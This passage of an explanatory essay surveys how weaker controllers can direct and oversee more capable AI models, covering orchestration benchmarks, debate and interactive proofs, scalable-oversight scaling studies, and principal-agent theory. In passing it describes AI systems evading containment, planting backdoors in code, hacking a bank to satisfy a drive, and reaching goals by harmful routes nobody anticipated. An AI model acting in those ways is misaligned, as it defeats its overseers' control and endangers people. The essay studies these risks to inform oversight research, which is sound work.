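| Orchestrator | LiveCodeBench | AIME | BigCodeBench | GPQA-D |
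|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, seven workers | 50.86 | 76.67 | 34.50 | 77.78 |
| GPT-5, three workers | 67.43 | 93.30 | 33.10 | 86.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, three workers | 70.29 | 93.30 | 35.13 | 87.62 |
| Conductor | 83.93 | 93.30 | 37.86 | 87.50 |

Most of the Conductor's advantage comes from LiveCodeBench, the only one of these four tests it had trained for. On the other three, the Conductor averages 72.9 and Gemini 72.0. Before training, the 7B model that Nielsen and colleagues turned into the Conductor was clearly a worse orchestrator than Gemini or GPT-5. So a small model can learn to orchestrate, and a much more capable one can do it nearly as well without that training, provided someone has removed the weakest workers from the team.

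Training therefore explains part of the conflict, but ability may still matter after training, because neither study trained a large orchestrator in the same way. The closest test compared the Conductor with a smaller version that has 3 billion parameters, and the larger model did better.

### Choosing workers and instructing them

The 3B Conductor learned to choose the same workers as the 7B one, in the same proportions. Both beat the other methods on LiveCodeBench, but the 7B version scored clearly higher than the 3B. Nielsen and colleagues read the two models' plans and attribute the difference to the instructions they gave the workers. In one example, the user wanted only the final result of a calculation, without explanations. The 3B Conductor passed this requirement on to the first worker, so the second worker, which was meant to check the calculation, had no reasoning to check. This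 resembles the mistakes in *PerspectiveGap*, where models left out context that several agents needed.

That comparison suggests that choosing workers takes less ability than instructing them, but it is based on reading examples. In a second experiment, Nielsen and colleagues measured the two more directly. They retrained the 7B Conductor so that it still chose the workers, their order and what each could see, but wrote no instructions. Every worker received the same request to solve the user's question.

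| | MATH500 | MMLU | RLPR | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Conductor | 89.33 | 93.14 | 42.63 | 64.29 | 72.35 |
| Without instructions | 88.50 | 92.75 | 41.95 | 58.62 | 70.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 85.30 | 91.53 | 39.57 | 40.14 | 64.14 |

Without written instructions, the Conductor kept about three-quarters of its advantage over Gemini. Its average was then almost the same as TRINITY's 70.44 on the same four tests, which TRINITY achieved with a much smaller selector. Instructions helped most on LiveCodeBench, whose problems have many constraints and formatting rules. On the other tests they added less than a point, which is close to the margin of error.

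Another comparison also suggests that these small orchestrators contribute mostly by choosing which models to use and in what order. When GPT-5 had to fill every position in the Conductor's plans, the system averaged 69.8 on AIME, BigCodeBench and GPQA-D, only slightly above the 68.6 of GPT-5 alone. With a free choice of workers, it averaged 72.9. Writing instructions also helps, and probably depends more on the orchestrator's ability than choosing workers does. But these tests consist of short, self-contained questions, and instructions could matter much more in a project that lasts for weeks and has no single question to give every worker.

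### Who does the planning

A strong orchestrator may also look important because it does the hardest part of the task itself. The manager in *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* has to state the cause of the bug, the places to edit and, ideally, the exact text to replace, which leaves the worker little to work out. In a comparison on 50 tasks, Sonnet directing GPT-5-mini solved 28 of the 29 that Sonnet solved alone, plus four others. We'd expect this result if Sonnet were solving the tasks and GPT-5-mini were only carrying out its instructions, although many of the 28 may have been easy.

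The other two studies from 2026 show similar signs. In the system that Żywot and colleagues built, letting the 8B orchestrator reason cut the number of tool calls per question from 2.7 to 1.1. If the orchestrator barely uses its workers, we would expect their size to stop mattering. In Jiang and colleagues' runs with a detailed central plan, the orchestrator chose the tools and often the values to enter, and the benchmark scored those same choices.

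The Conductor's plans left much of the thinking to the models it directed. For LiveCodeBench problems, it typically had Gemini and Claude work out an approach before GPT-5 wrote the code. Sometimes it also asked Gemini to divide the task into parts for the other models, a habit that Nielsen and colleagues call "task abdication". In those cases, the Conductor still formally decided which model did what, but Gemini largely decided how to solve the problem.

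This also helps explain why Jiang and colleagues found that the orchestrator mattered most, while Kim and colleagues found that weak workers hurt web research teams more than a weak orchestrator did. The workers in Kim and colleagues' study had to do the research themselves, whereas many of the specialists in Jiang and colleagues' study only had to carry out a detailed plan. In both studies, ability mattered most in the part of the system that had the hardest thinking to do.

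The evidence for this account is still limited. GPT-4o-mini, the strongest orchestrator in the building experiment, was a small commercial model even in 2024, and newer models outperform those that the Conductor and the trained 8B orchestrator directed. Nearly all the tests have answers that a program can check, which also made it possible to train the small orchestrators. A better experiment would train small and large orchestrators the same way, pair each with weak and strong workers, and vary who writes the plan.

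If the account is right, a captain who can't plot a course can still tell the navigator to plan a route and the helmsman to follow it. On a ship with no navigator, the captain has to plot the course.

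## Judging work the controller could not have done

Checking an answer is sometimes far easier than finding it. A captain who can't plot a course still has to decide whether to follow the one the navigator plots, and may be able to judge it despite lacking the skill to produce it.

For example, someone looking for the prime factors of 10,579 by trying each prime in turn has to try nineteen that fail before reaching 71, but anyone given the answer, 71 × 149, can check it with one multiplication. The advantage of checking grows with the size of the number. Nobody knows an efficient way to factor the product of two very large random primes, but any computer can multiply them almost instantly.

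A program runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, which would mean that for some questions, checking the evidence is easier than finding the answer, but nobody has proved it.

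### Hiring in a field one can't judge

Outside mathematics, a controller often has no such check. In *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020), John Wentworth argued that even great wealth can't make up for the lack of one. Louis XV of France died of smallpox in May 1774. That same year, an English farmer named Benjamin Jesty protected his family by infecting them with cowpox, a mild disease of cattle. The king could have offered a fortune for such a treatment, but many healers would have come forward, many sincere and nearly all wrong, and he couldn't have picked out Jesty. Wentworth applied the argument to AI in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). People who don't understand a research problem can't tell a good solution from a merely plausible one, so their understanding limits what they can delegate.

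One reply is that many products are hard to make but easy to assess. Hardly anybody could have designed Apollo 11, but everybody could see that the astronauts had walked on the Moon and come home. President Kennedy could have offered a prize for that without knowing any rocketry. Someone who could not have invented a vaccine can still count how many vaccinated and unvaccinated people fall ill. On this view, Louis XV mainly lacked an accepted way of testing treatments.

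The reply works where failures show up early and clearly. It works less well for a bridge that will stand for five years and collapse in the sixth. The client could hire an inspector, but would then have to judge the inspector. This regress, like the homunculus regress, ends only if some step in the chain is simple enough for the client to check directly.

### Questioning someone who knows more

A limited checker can verify more than it could work out alone by asking questions. In an interactive proof, introduced in 1985, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that doesn't trust it. The verifier has only polynomial time but can use random numbers.

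Suppose a steward says that two wines taste different, but the captain has a heavy cold and can't taste anything. Out of the steward's sight, the captain tosses a coin to choose which wine to pour, then asks the steward which it is. If the wines are identical, the steward can only guess, and has about one chance in a million of being right twenty times in a row. After twenty right answers, the captain can be confident that the wines differ.

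The same approach works for arithmetic. Suppose an alarm has two switches, *x* and *y*, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and sounds when at least one is on. The formula *x* + *y* − *xy* gives 1 when the alarm sounds and 0 when it doesn't. The engineer claims that three of the four settings sound the alarm, and the captain checks this as follows.

1. The engineer adds up the formula for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 and reports the total, *x* + 1. The captain tries *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 and gets 1 + 2 = 3, as claimed.
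2. The captain picks a random number for *x*, say 5, which makes the reported total 6, and asks the engineer to justify that. The engineer reports that the formula is now 5 − 4*y*. The captain tries *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 and gets 5 + 1 = 6.
3. The captain picks a random number for *y*, say 7. The engineer's last report gives 5 − 28 = −23. The original formula gives 5 + 7 − 35 = −23, so the captain accepts the claim.

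An engineer who claimed that all four settings sound the alarm would need a false report in the first step, such as 2*x* + 1, which gives 1 + 3 = 4. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so at a random *x* the false report will almost certainly differ from the true one. At *x* = 5, the engineer would need another false report to defend 11 when the true figure is 6. In the last step the captain checks the result against the original formula, which the engineer can't change.

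With two switches this saves the captain no work. A hundred switches have about 10³⁰ settings, but the questioning takes only a hundred rounds. (The full version does its arithmetic modulo a large prime, which stops the numbers from growing too long.)

This method, the sum-check protocol, led to Adi Shamir's proof that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions that a verifier can settle through an interactive proof. PSPACE is the class that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in any board game with a reasonable limit on the number of turns. If PSPACE is larger than P, as nearly all computer scientists believe, a verifier of modest power can check answers that it could not have worked out itself.

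The theorem requires a question stated precisely enough for a computer, a verifier that applies the rules without mistakes, and a prover that can work out the answers, which no real machine could do for many PSPACE questions. If the prover can predict the verifier's questions, the verifier can settle only NP questions, so much of its power comes from making random choices, which takes no intelligence.

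### Debate

A judge can also set one expert against another. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI models answer a question and take turns making short statements, after which a person decides which model gave more true and useful information. Asked where the judge should go on holiday, one model might suggest Alaska and the other Bali. The first might object that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second might answer that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to consider every fact about Alaska and Bali, because each model is trying to win and so has an incentive to attack the other's weakest point.

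With perfect debaters, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any PSPACE question in this way. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 2¹⁰⁰. Alice gives a total for the whole range and a total for each half. If her total for the whole range is wrong, her total for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After a hundred rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

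*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) showed that the judge doesn't need to read much either. One debater writes out every step of a computation, the other disputes one step, and the judge looks only at that step. For a computation with a million elementary logical steps, the judge has to read about 23 bits, 20 to find the disputed step and three to check it. This result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

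Whether debate works with real debaters depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that experiments have to settle whether it holds in a given setting. Their own experiment was encouraging but very simple. Two programs debated which digit a picture showed, revealing pixels to a classifier that received no other input. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

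### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people, many about physics, and found cases where the central claim fails. A debater defending a wrong answer could often give a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Factoring is a simple example. Quick tests can show that a huge number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. Suppose a debater says that such a number has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. At least one of these claims must be false, but the opponent can only say that there is a mistake somewhere. An opponent who could always tell which claim was false would be able to factor the number, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently.

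A judge has trouble telling a long argument with a hidden flaw from a long, honest one that a dishonest critic is attacking. In both cases one debater says there is probably a flaw, and almost every step the judge checks is right. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for mistakes or robust enough to survive a few. They think many important decisions have no such argument behind them. An expert can be justifiably 90% sure of something yet unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An experienced engineer who thinks an engine sounds wrong may be in this position.

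One solution, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), lets an honest debater win with a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent who uses far more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, which makes debate much less convenient.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the second debater's job. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find a false one. Alice picks a subclaim where she thinks his estimate is off, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. She scores points to the extent that she corrects him in the right direction.

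Suppose one of Alice's four subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 25% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob is wrong by only 25 percentage points. If she does the same at the next level, he is wrong by only about 6 points. Alice therefore gains little from an argument that confuses them both. If she knows that her subclaims are true, she can continue down to something a human judge can check, where the rewards are largest and Bob is penalized most for unjustified doubts.

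Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can do well on average against false arguments without vastly more computing power than the prover, provided that each claim splits into only a few subclaims. For *q* subclaims, the bound on Bob's work includes the factor *q* × 2³*^q*, which is about 16,000 for four subclaims and over ten billion for ten. (The first version of the main theorem contained an error, which a revision in July 2026 corrects.)

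The honest prover also needs a stable argument, one in which small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the conclusion that most studies support it is fairly stable, because a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. A proof that fails if any one of a thousand steps fails is much less stable. When Alice has only unstable arguments, the judge will reject her claim even if it is true, so a captain using this method would turn down some good plans.

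### Simple controllers with a clear limit

Control engineers can also use a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, by pairing it with a simple one they have verified. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes this design, called Simplex. The complex controller runs the machine only in states from which the simple one could still keep it safe. When the machine nears the limit of those states, the simple controller takes over.

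In one of Sha's examples, a student has to sort a list and can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. If the fast program can only rearrange the items, the student can run it first and then run the slow program on the result. If the fast program's output is in order, the slow program finishes almost at once. Otherwise, the slow program sorts the list correctly.

For a ship, suppose a sophisticated autopilot is heading towards a reef at the ship's top speed of 5 metres per second. The simple controller can only put the engines full astern, which slows the ship by 0.02 metres per second every second. To stop, the ship needs

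5² ÷ (2 × 0.02) = 625 metres.

If a safety program checks the ship's position every ten seconds, the ship can cover another 50 metres before the next check. So the simple controller should take over if the reef is less than 675 metres away at any check. At greater distances, the autopilot can steer any course.

The simple part needs the positions of the ship and the reef, the ship's response to full astern, and the distance the autopilot could take the ship before the next check. It does not need the reasons for the autopilot's course. The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement, with a secondary flight controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

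Few tasks have such a clear limit. Nobody can measure how close a plan for repairing an engine is to failing, and there may be no simple action that would rescue a bad repair. Simplex also protects against disaster but doesn't ensure good work, so it would never switch away from an autopilot that steered in circles in open water.

A statistical limit can sometimes replace a physical one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines conformal techniques, which use past cases to set a threshold that keeps errors below a chosen rate, with methods for making AI agents cautious. This combination provides formal guarantees for agents that take many actions in a row. But conformal guarantees generally depend on new cases resembling past ones, and a controller often needs the most help with unfamiliar work.

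### How well weak judges do

In an early experiment, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues had people answer difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable language model (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, 2022). The participants did substantially better than the model alone, and better than people without it.

The first debate studies had conflicting results. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates didn't help people answer questions about stories, but in 2023 Michael and colleagues found that debate did help with questions from the same collection. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists the second group's explanations: their judges could question the debaters and decide when to stop, and couldn't read the story at all, while Parrish and colleagues had let judges read it briefly.

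Two studies from 2024 used language models as debaters. Khan and colleagues had them debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and weaker language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks. Debate worked better than a single adviser told to argue for a randomly chosen answer, but it clearly beat judges working alone only when the debaters had read something that the judges hadn't. These studies therefore mostly show that debate can help a judge who lacks information, and they are much weaker evidence about a judge who has all the facts but less general ability.

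A weak system can also train a stronger one instead of judging each answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains weak-to-strong generalisation, in which researchers fine-tune a strong model on a weaker model's labels and test whether it outperforms the weaker model. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the weaker model's score and the score GPT-4 would have reached with correct labels. For example, if those scores were 60 and 90, GPT-4 would score about 75 when trained on the weaker model's labels. It recovered much less of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer.

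The pupil can outperform its teacher because it already has most of the relevant ability, and even faulty labels indicate which task it should do. The teacher doesn't get better at recognising good answers, so a controller that relied on this method would still need another way to check whether it had worked.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, examined how an overseer's success depends on the capability gap. They had language models play four games in which one model oversees or judges others, and rated them with the Elo system from chess. If the opponent's rating in a game is *D* points above the overseer's, then

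overseer's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*D* ÷ 400)).

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent therefore wins one game in eleven. These ratings measure skill at one game. To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. They then estimated how skill in each game rises with general ability.

The table shows their estimates for an overseer whose general rating is 400 points lower than that of the model it oversees.

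| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | help a group identify its one hostile member | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | find a fault that another model has put into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | keep an AI contained in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

The debate estimate implies almost no useful judgement at that gap, even though it is much higher than the others, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. In the other games, random play almost never succeeds. All four estimates come from fitted curves, and success falls further as the gap grows. Oversight can also happen in stages, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees an even stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages with an 80% chance each would all succeed only 51% of the time.

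The outcome depends on the task as well as the gap in ability. In debate, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In the code game, general ability helped the models that wrote the faulty programs much more than it helped the reviewers. The comparison between games is probably more reliable than the percentages, because the models date from early 2025 or before and the games are much simpler than real supervision.

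Engels and colleagues also expect skill at any game to level off as players become more intelligent. They give the example of a game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who starts with 1 and then stops at 6, 11 and 16 always wins, so further intelligence doesn't help either player. If judging some kind of work is like this, the controller needs a certain level of ability but doesn't have to be more capable than the module.

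### A manager who can reject work

Many AI systems give a manager model the power to send work back for revision. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) tested whether this power improves business reports about laptops. Each team had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager. In one kind of team, the manager could reject any worker's output and order a revision, up to twice per report. In the other, which they call flat, the manager could only comment. Both kinds of team wrote a report on each of 43 laptops, with the same models in the same roles. The researchers assigned the roles at random to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though one model never served as manager.

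The same five models then scored all 86 reports from 1 to 5. Utility combines how practical a report is, how well it explains causes and how deep its strategic analysis is.

| Average per report | Manager can only comment | Manager can reject work |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | 4.72 | 4.62 |
| Conciseness | 4.18 | 3.98 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 words | 3.30 | 5.03 |
| Tokens (pieces of text processed) | 49,370 | 74,781 |
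| Time in seconds | 210 | 282 |

Giving the manager the power to reject work made reports slightly worse and considerably more expensive. Agachan and colleagues traced the difference to the revisions. The writer's first draft under such a manager was statistically indistinguishable from the flat team's report. When the manager ordered a revision, the writer typically kept 88% of the draft and added qualifications such as "may" and "could". In the 11 cases where the manager never used its power, the reports scored slightly higher than the flat team's, though the difference could be chance.

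The extra hedging is the most secure finding, because a program counted the words. Some of it may have been justified, though, since a word count can't distinguish honest uncertainty from evasion. The quality scores are less certain because the five models often disagreed about how good a report was, although all of them favoured the flat teams on utility. Two people also compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which team wrote each one. They preferred the flat team's report in 21 of the 39 cases where they chose a winner, but one of them usually chose it and the other usually chose the alternative.

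Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's authority improves quality when the manager can verify the work, and otherwise harms it. Their experiment supports only the claim about harm. The laptop's specifications were the only part of a report that a manager could easily verify, and they were completely correct in 85 of the 86 reports, so there was almost nothing to correct. The managers came from the same pool as the workers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a more capable manager would have ordered better revisions. In *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, where the manager was clearly the stronger model, reviewing alone added only two percentage points.

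Agachan and colleagues recommend that a manager send work back only when a specific check fails, for instance when a section is missing or a claim doesn't match its source. A manager needs much less ability to act on a failed check than to decide whether a strategic analysis is deep enough.

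## Setting the goals of more capable modules

A controller needs a goal before it can judge a module's work. Stating that goal may be the easiest part of a simple controller's job, since even a shipowner who has never been to sea can name a port. But the module may have goals of its own, and the stated goal may differ from the intended one. Both problems could get worse as the module becomes more capable than the controller.

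### A steering system in the brain

In Steve Byrnes's account of the brain, a small part with no concept of debt or chess sets the goals of a much larger part that understands both. His post *Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, divides the brain by whether its parts have to learn what they do. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and cerebellum, makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume. It learns from scratch, so its outputs are random at first and become useful only with experience. The steering subsystem is the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The genome builds in its rules, such as getting goosebumps in the cold or making food more rewarding when the body is short of it.

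The steering subsystem directs the learning subsystem mostly through reward signals. A squirrel's cortex and a person's cortex may learn in similar ways, but they learn different things because different events bring rewards. In Byrnes's deliberately simplified example, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while a person's brainstem rewards high social status.

The steering subsystem can't directly reward getting out of debt, because it has no access to the concept. Such goals arise from innate drives together with what the cortex has learned about the world. The simpler steering subsystem determines what feels good or bad, and the more capable cortex works out what to aim for as a result.

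The steering subsystem also has its own senses. To a mouse, a dark blob expanding overhead often means a bird, and a brainstem circuit connects a detector for such blobs directly to running away. The genome couldn't have used the visual cortex for this, because nothing fixes in advance which cortical cells might learn to recognise birds. The steering subsystem therefore has a cruder visual processor, the superior colliculus, and doesn't depend on the more capable cortex to detect danger.

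Byrnes cites the share of the brain taken up by the telencephalon, which consists mostly of structures that learn from scratch. It is 87% in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. These figures support the idea that the learning part supplies most of the intelligence, but they reveal little about where goals come from. His better evidence on goals comes from people he calls high-functioning sociopaths, who can understand ethics and carry out elaborate plans but seem to lack some of the usual social drives. Their example suggests that very capable minds can apparently have quite different motivations.

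Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises the account as a remarkable synthesis, though the essay's author isn't a neutral judge, having proposed a related idea in 2016. Byrnes's account resembles the "triune brain", a discredited theory in which evolution stacked a mammal's brain on top of a reptile's, but in his version both subsystems are at least half a billion years old and developed together. He agrees that the older theory is rubbish, since the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all its layers.

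A harder objection is that people often defy their drives, as when a hunger striker refuses food for a political cause. Byrnes holds that every motivation ultimately comes from the steering subsystem, so he would presumably trace the striker's resolve to some other drive, such as a sense of fairness. That may be right, but a theory that can explain both eating and refusing to eat is hard to test. His explanation also means that the steering subsystem controls the cortex only loosely, since it supplies the ingredients of a person's goals but cannot determine which cause the person adopts.

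Byrnes thinks AI developers could build in drives unlike any animal's, such as a drive to increase a bank balance. He expects that drive to work well until the AI becomes competent enough to borrow money or hack the bank. The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins, who also divides the brain into two parts, is less worried. He argues that the neocortex only learns a model of the world and has no goals, so copying it would be safe. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build a cortex alone. A useful AI will need something to steer it, and nobody yet knows how to write a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants.

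### Managers that reward obedience

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, offers a simpler case that researchers can inspect completely. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) describes a hierarchy of managers that learned to find a goal in a maze of 32 by 32 squares. Each manager was responsible for a block of the maze and had four sub-managers, one for each quarter of the block. A manager could order a move north, south, east or west, or a search of the current area, but only the lowest level moved through the maze.

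Dayan and Hinton used two rules. Under "reward hiding", a manager rewarded a sub-manager for obeying, even if the order turned out to be a mistake. A sub-manager that disobeyed got nothing, even if it happened to reach its manager's goal. The lower levels could therefore become good at moving around the maze before the system had ever found the goal. Under "information hiding", each manager received only as much detail about the maze as its choices required. A manager choosing between quarters of the maze had to consider only four places instead of all 1,024 squares.

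The sub-managers treated each order as part of their situation and learned by trial and error which responses earned a reward, so they didn't need to understand the orders at first.

This system started more slowly than ordinary reinforcement learning because it wasted moves on orders that the lower levels couldn't yet carry out. Later it found the goal faster, and the pattern was similar after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal. They advised caution about the comparison because they had made little effort to tune either system. They also found that the coarse view sometimes led the system to take a poor route because of where the boundaries between blocks fell. In other tasks, a manager's view might leave out something essential. Other researchers later built similar hierarchies from neural networks, in which the upper level sets what the lower one should achieve but not how.

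So a manager can set useful goals while knowing much less than its workers about how to reach them. But these workers had no goals until their managers rewarded them, and a manager could always tell whether a worker had obeyed. A ship's engineer, by contrast, already has her own career plans when she comes aboard, and she can say that she serviced a pump when she didn't.

### Hinton against LeCun

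Geoffrey Hinton, who designed that hierarchy with Dayan, has since become well known for doubting that people can control AI more intelligent than themselves. In a 2023 CNN interview, he said he knew of very few cases where something less intelligent controls something more intelligent. At the Ai4 conference in August 2025, he said the only model we have of such control is a baby and its mother. The baby gets its way because evolution gave the mother instincts that make its crying hard to ignore. Hinton argued that trying to keep a much more intelligent AI submissive won't work because it will find ways around the restrictions. He wants developers to give AI something like a maternal instinct, though he admitted he didn't know how.

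Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's own idea. LeCun wants AI systems that can pursue only the objectives people give them, within fixed limits, and he named submission to humans and empathy as two of those objectives. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that people needn't feel threatened by AI assistants more intelligent than themselves, just as a manager shouldn't feel threatened by more intelligent staff. He said he had often managed such people himself.

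LeCun (2022) set out the design behind this view in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The design has six modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts the results of different actions, and a short-term memory keeps track of events. A cost module rates how uncomfortable each state is for the system as a single number, and an actor looks for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. The sixth module, the configurator, adjusts the others for the task at hand. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes this role as "executive control".

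Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) briefly describe the two parts of the cost module. The intrinsic cost never changes, and the critic learns to predict its future value. The intrinsic cost therefore resembles Byrnes's steering subsystem, a fixed part that determines what a learning system tries to avoid. The intrinsic cost could be quite simple, but the configurator looks much more demanding because it has to turn a task into settings for every other module. LeCun left open how the configurator would learn to divide a complicated task into smaller goals.

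Keeping the intrinsic cost fixed stops the system from training its own drives away but doesn't ensure that those drives are the right ones. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Byrnes argues that the design could lead to kind and controllable AI only if somebody solves the hard problem of what to put in the intrinsic cost.

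Hinton and LeCun therefore agree that a less intelligent party can influence a more intelligent one through drives that something else has built in, but they disagree about how hard those drives are to build. Their analogies don't resolve this disagreement. Human staff may be more intelligent than their manager, but not enormously so, and they also have salaries, laws and colleagues to consider. A baby controls its mother only in certain respects, since she still decides when it goes to bed, and it had no part in the very long process of natural selection that produced her instincts.

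### Paying for what one can measure

Economists have a more precise way of asking how to direct someone who has other aims. They call the person who delegates work the principal and the person who does it the agent. The principal can't observe the agent's effort *e*, only the output *y*, which is effort plus noise:

*y* = *e* + noise.

The principal pays a fixed amount *a* plus a bonus *b* for each unit of output, so pay is *a* + *by*. Effort costs the agent *ce*²/2, where *c* is smaller for a more capable agent. If the noise averages zero, the agent can expect to gain

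*a* + *be* − *ce*²/2.

One more unit of effort brings the agent *b* and costs about *ce*. The agent therefore works until the two are equal, which gives

*e* = *b*/*c*.

Suppose the owner of a ship pays the engineer half of what each unit of output is worth, so *b* = 0.5. An engineer whose *c* is 0.05 puts in 10 units of effort, and one who finds the work half as hard, with *c* = 0.025, puts in 20. To benefit, the owner only has to observe the output and pay, and doesn't have to know anything about engines.

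Choosing the best bonus takes more knowledge. If the engineer dislikes risk, a large bonus makes her income depend heavily on luck, and she will want more fixed pay to make up for it. In the standard version of the model, the best bonus is

*b* = 1 ÷ (1 + *rcσ*²),

where *r* is how much she dislikes risk and *σ*² is the variance of the noise. To use this formula, the owner needs a reasonable idea of the engineer's costs and attitudes, but still not of how she runs the engine.

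Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 what can go wrong when the agent has a second task that the principal can't measure. Suppose the engineer can spend her time making the ship faster, which the log records, or on maintenance, which it doesn't. She would willingly work eight hours a day for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides them, so the owner asks for four hours of each and gets them.

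The owner then offers a bonus of 1 for each hour's worth of extra speed. Let the burden on the engineer of working *t* hours in total be 0.5 × (*t* − 8)²/2, in the same units as the bonus. An extra hour on speed earns her 1, while an hour on maintenance earns her nothing and is just as tiring. She therefore works until 0.5 × (*t* − 8) = 1, which is ten hours, and spends all ten on speed. She works two hours more than before the bonus, but no longer does the four hours of maintenance.

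In such a case, the owner does better to pay a fixed salary, even though part of the work is easy to measure. Holmström and Milgrom used this to explain why employers often avoid performance pay. For example, rewarding teachers for their pupils' test scores may draw effort away from what the tests don't cover.

The fixed salary worked only because the engineer was willing to put in eight hours anyway and to divide them as the owner asked. A controller that can't measure everything it wants therefore depends partly on the module's own motives.

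### Are cleverer agents worse agents?

The economist Robin Hanson applied this theory to AI in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He argued that economists have found many things that make agents harder to direct, including hidden actions, noisy results and impatience, but have not found that smarter agents are worse, all else equal. Their models usually have perfectly rational agents, and still predict only modest losses for the principal. Hanson was responding to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had warned that machine learning makes systems better at reaching goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or fewer complaints to the police, and that these goals may differ from what people want.

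Hanson asks us to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He suspects that the child would be better off with more capable managers.

Stuart Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019), pointed to child rulers who lost power to the people around them. A reader replied that this selection is biased, because advisers have deposed plenty of adult rulers too. If advisers depose children no more often than adults, that would suggest a wider gap in ability between ruler and adviser doesn't make a takeover more likely, but nobody in the exchange had the rates.

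In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) report that an extensive search turned up only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that economists could model such principals but mostly hadn't, because their research questions didn't require it. So Hanson is right that this literature doesn't show smarter agents to be worse, but it has hardly examined agents who reason better than their principals.

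Carlier and Davidson also found that most models assume the principal knows every action the agent could take, but in the usual story of an AI accident, the AI reaches its goal in a harmful way that nobody had thought of. They asked the economist Daniel Garrett about an example they half-remembered from a book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which an AI must reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Garrett replied that if the principal expects the agent to capture carbon, and doesn't think of a chemical reaction that would also work but would kill everyone, she could end up rewarding the agent for killing everyone. He suggested that economists may give such cases little attention because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumptions. LeCun has said that harmful actions "are easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective", but Carlier and Davidson point out that these models can't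 be used to test whether he would have thought of every term he needed.

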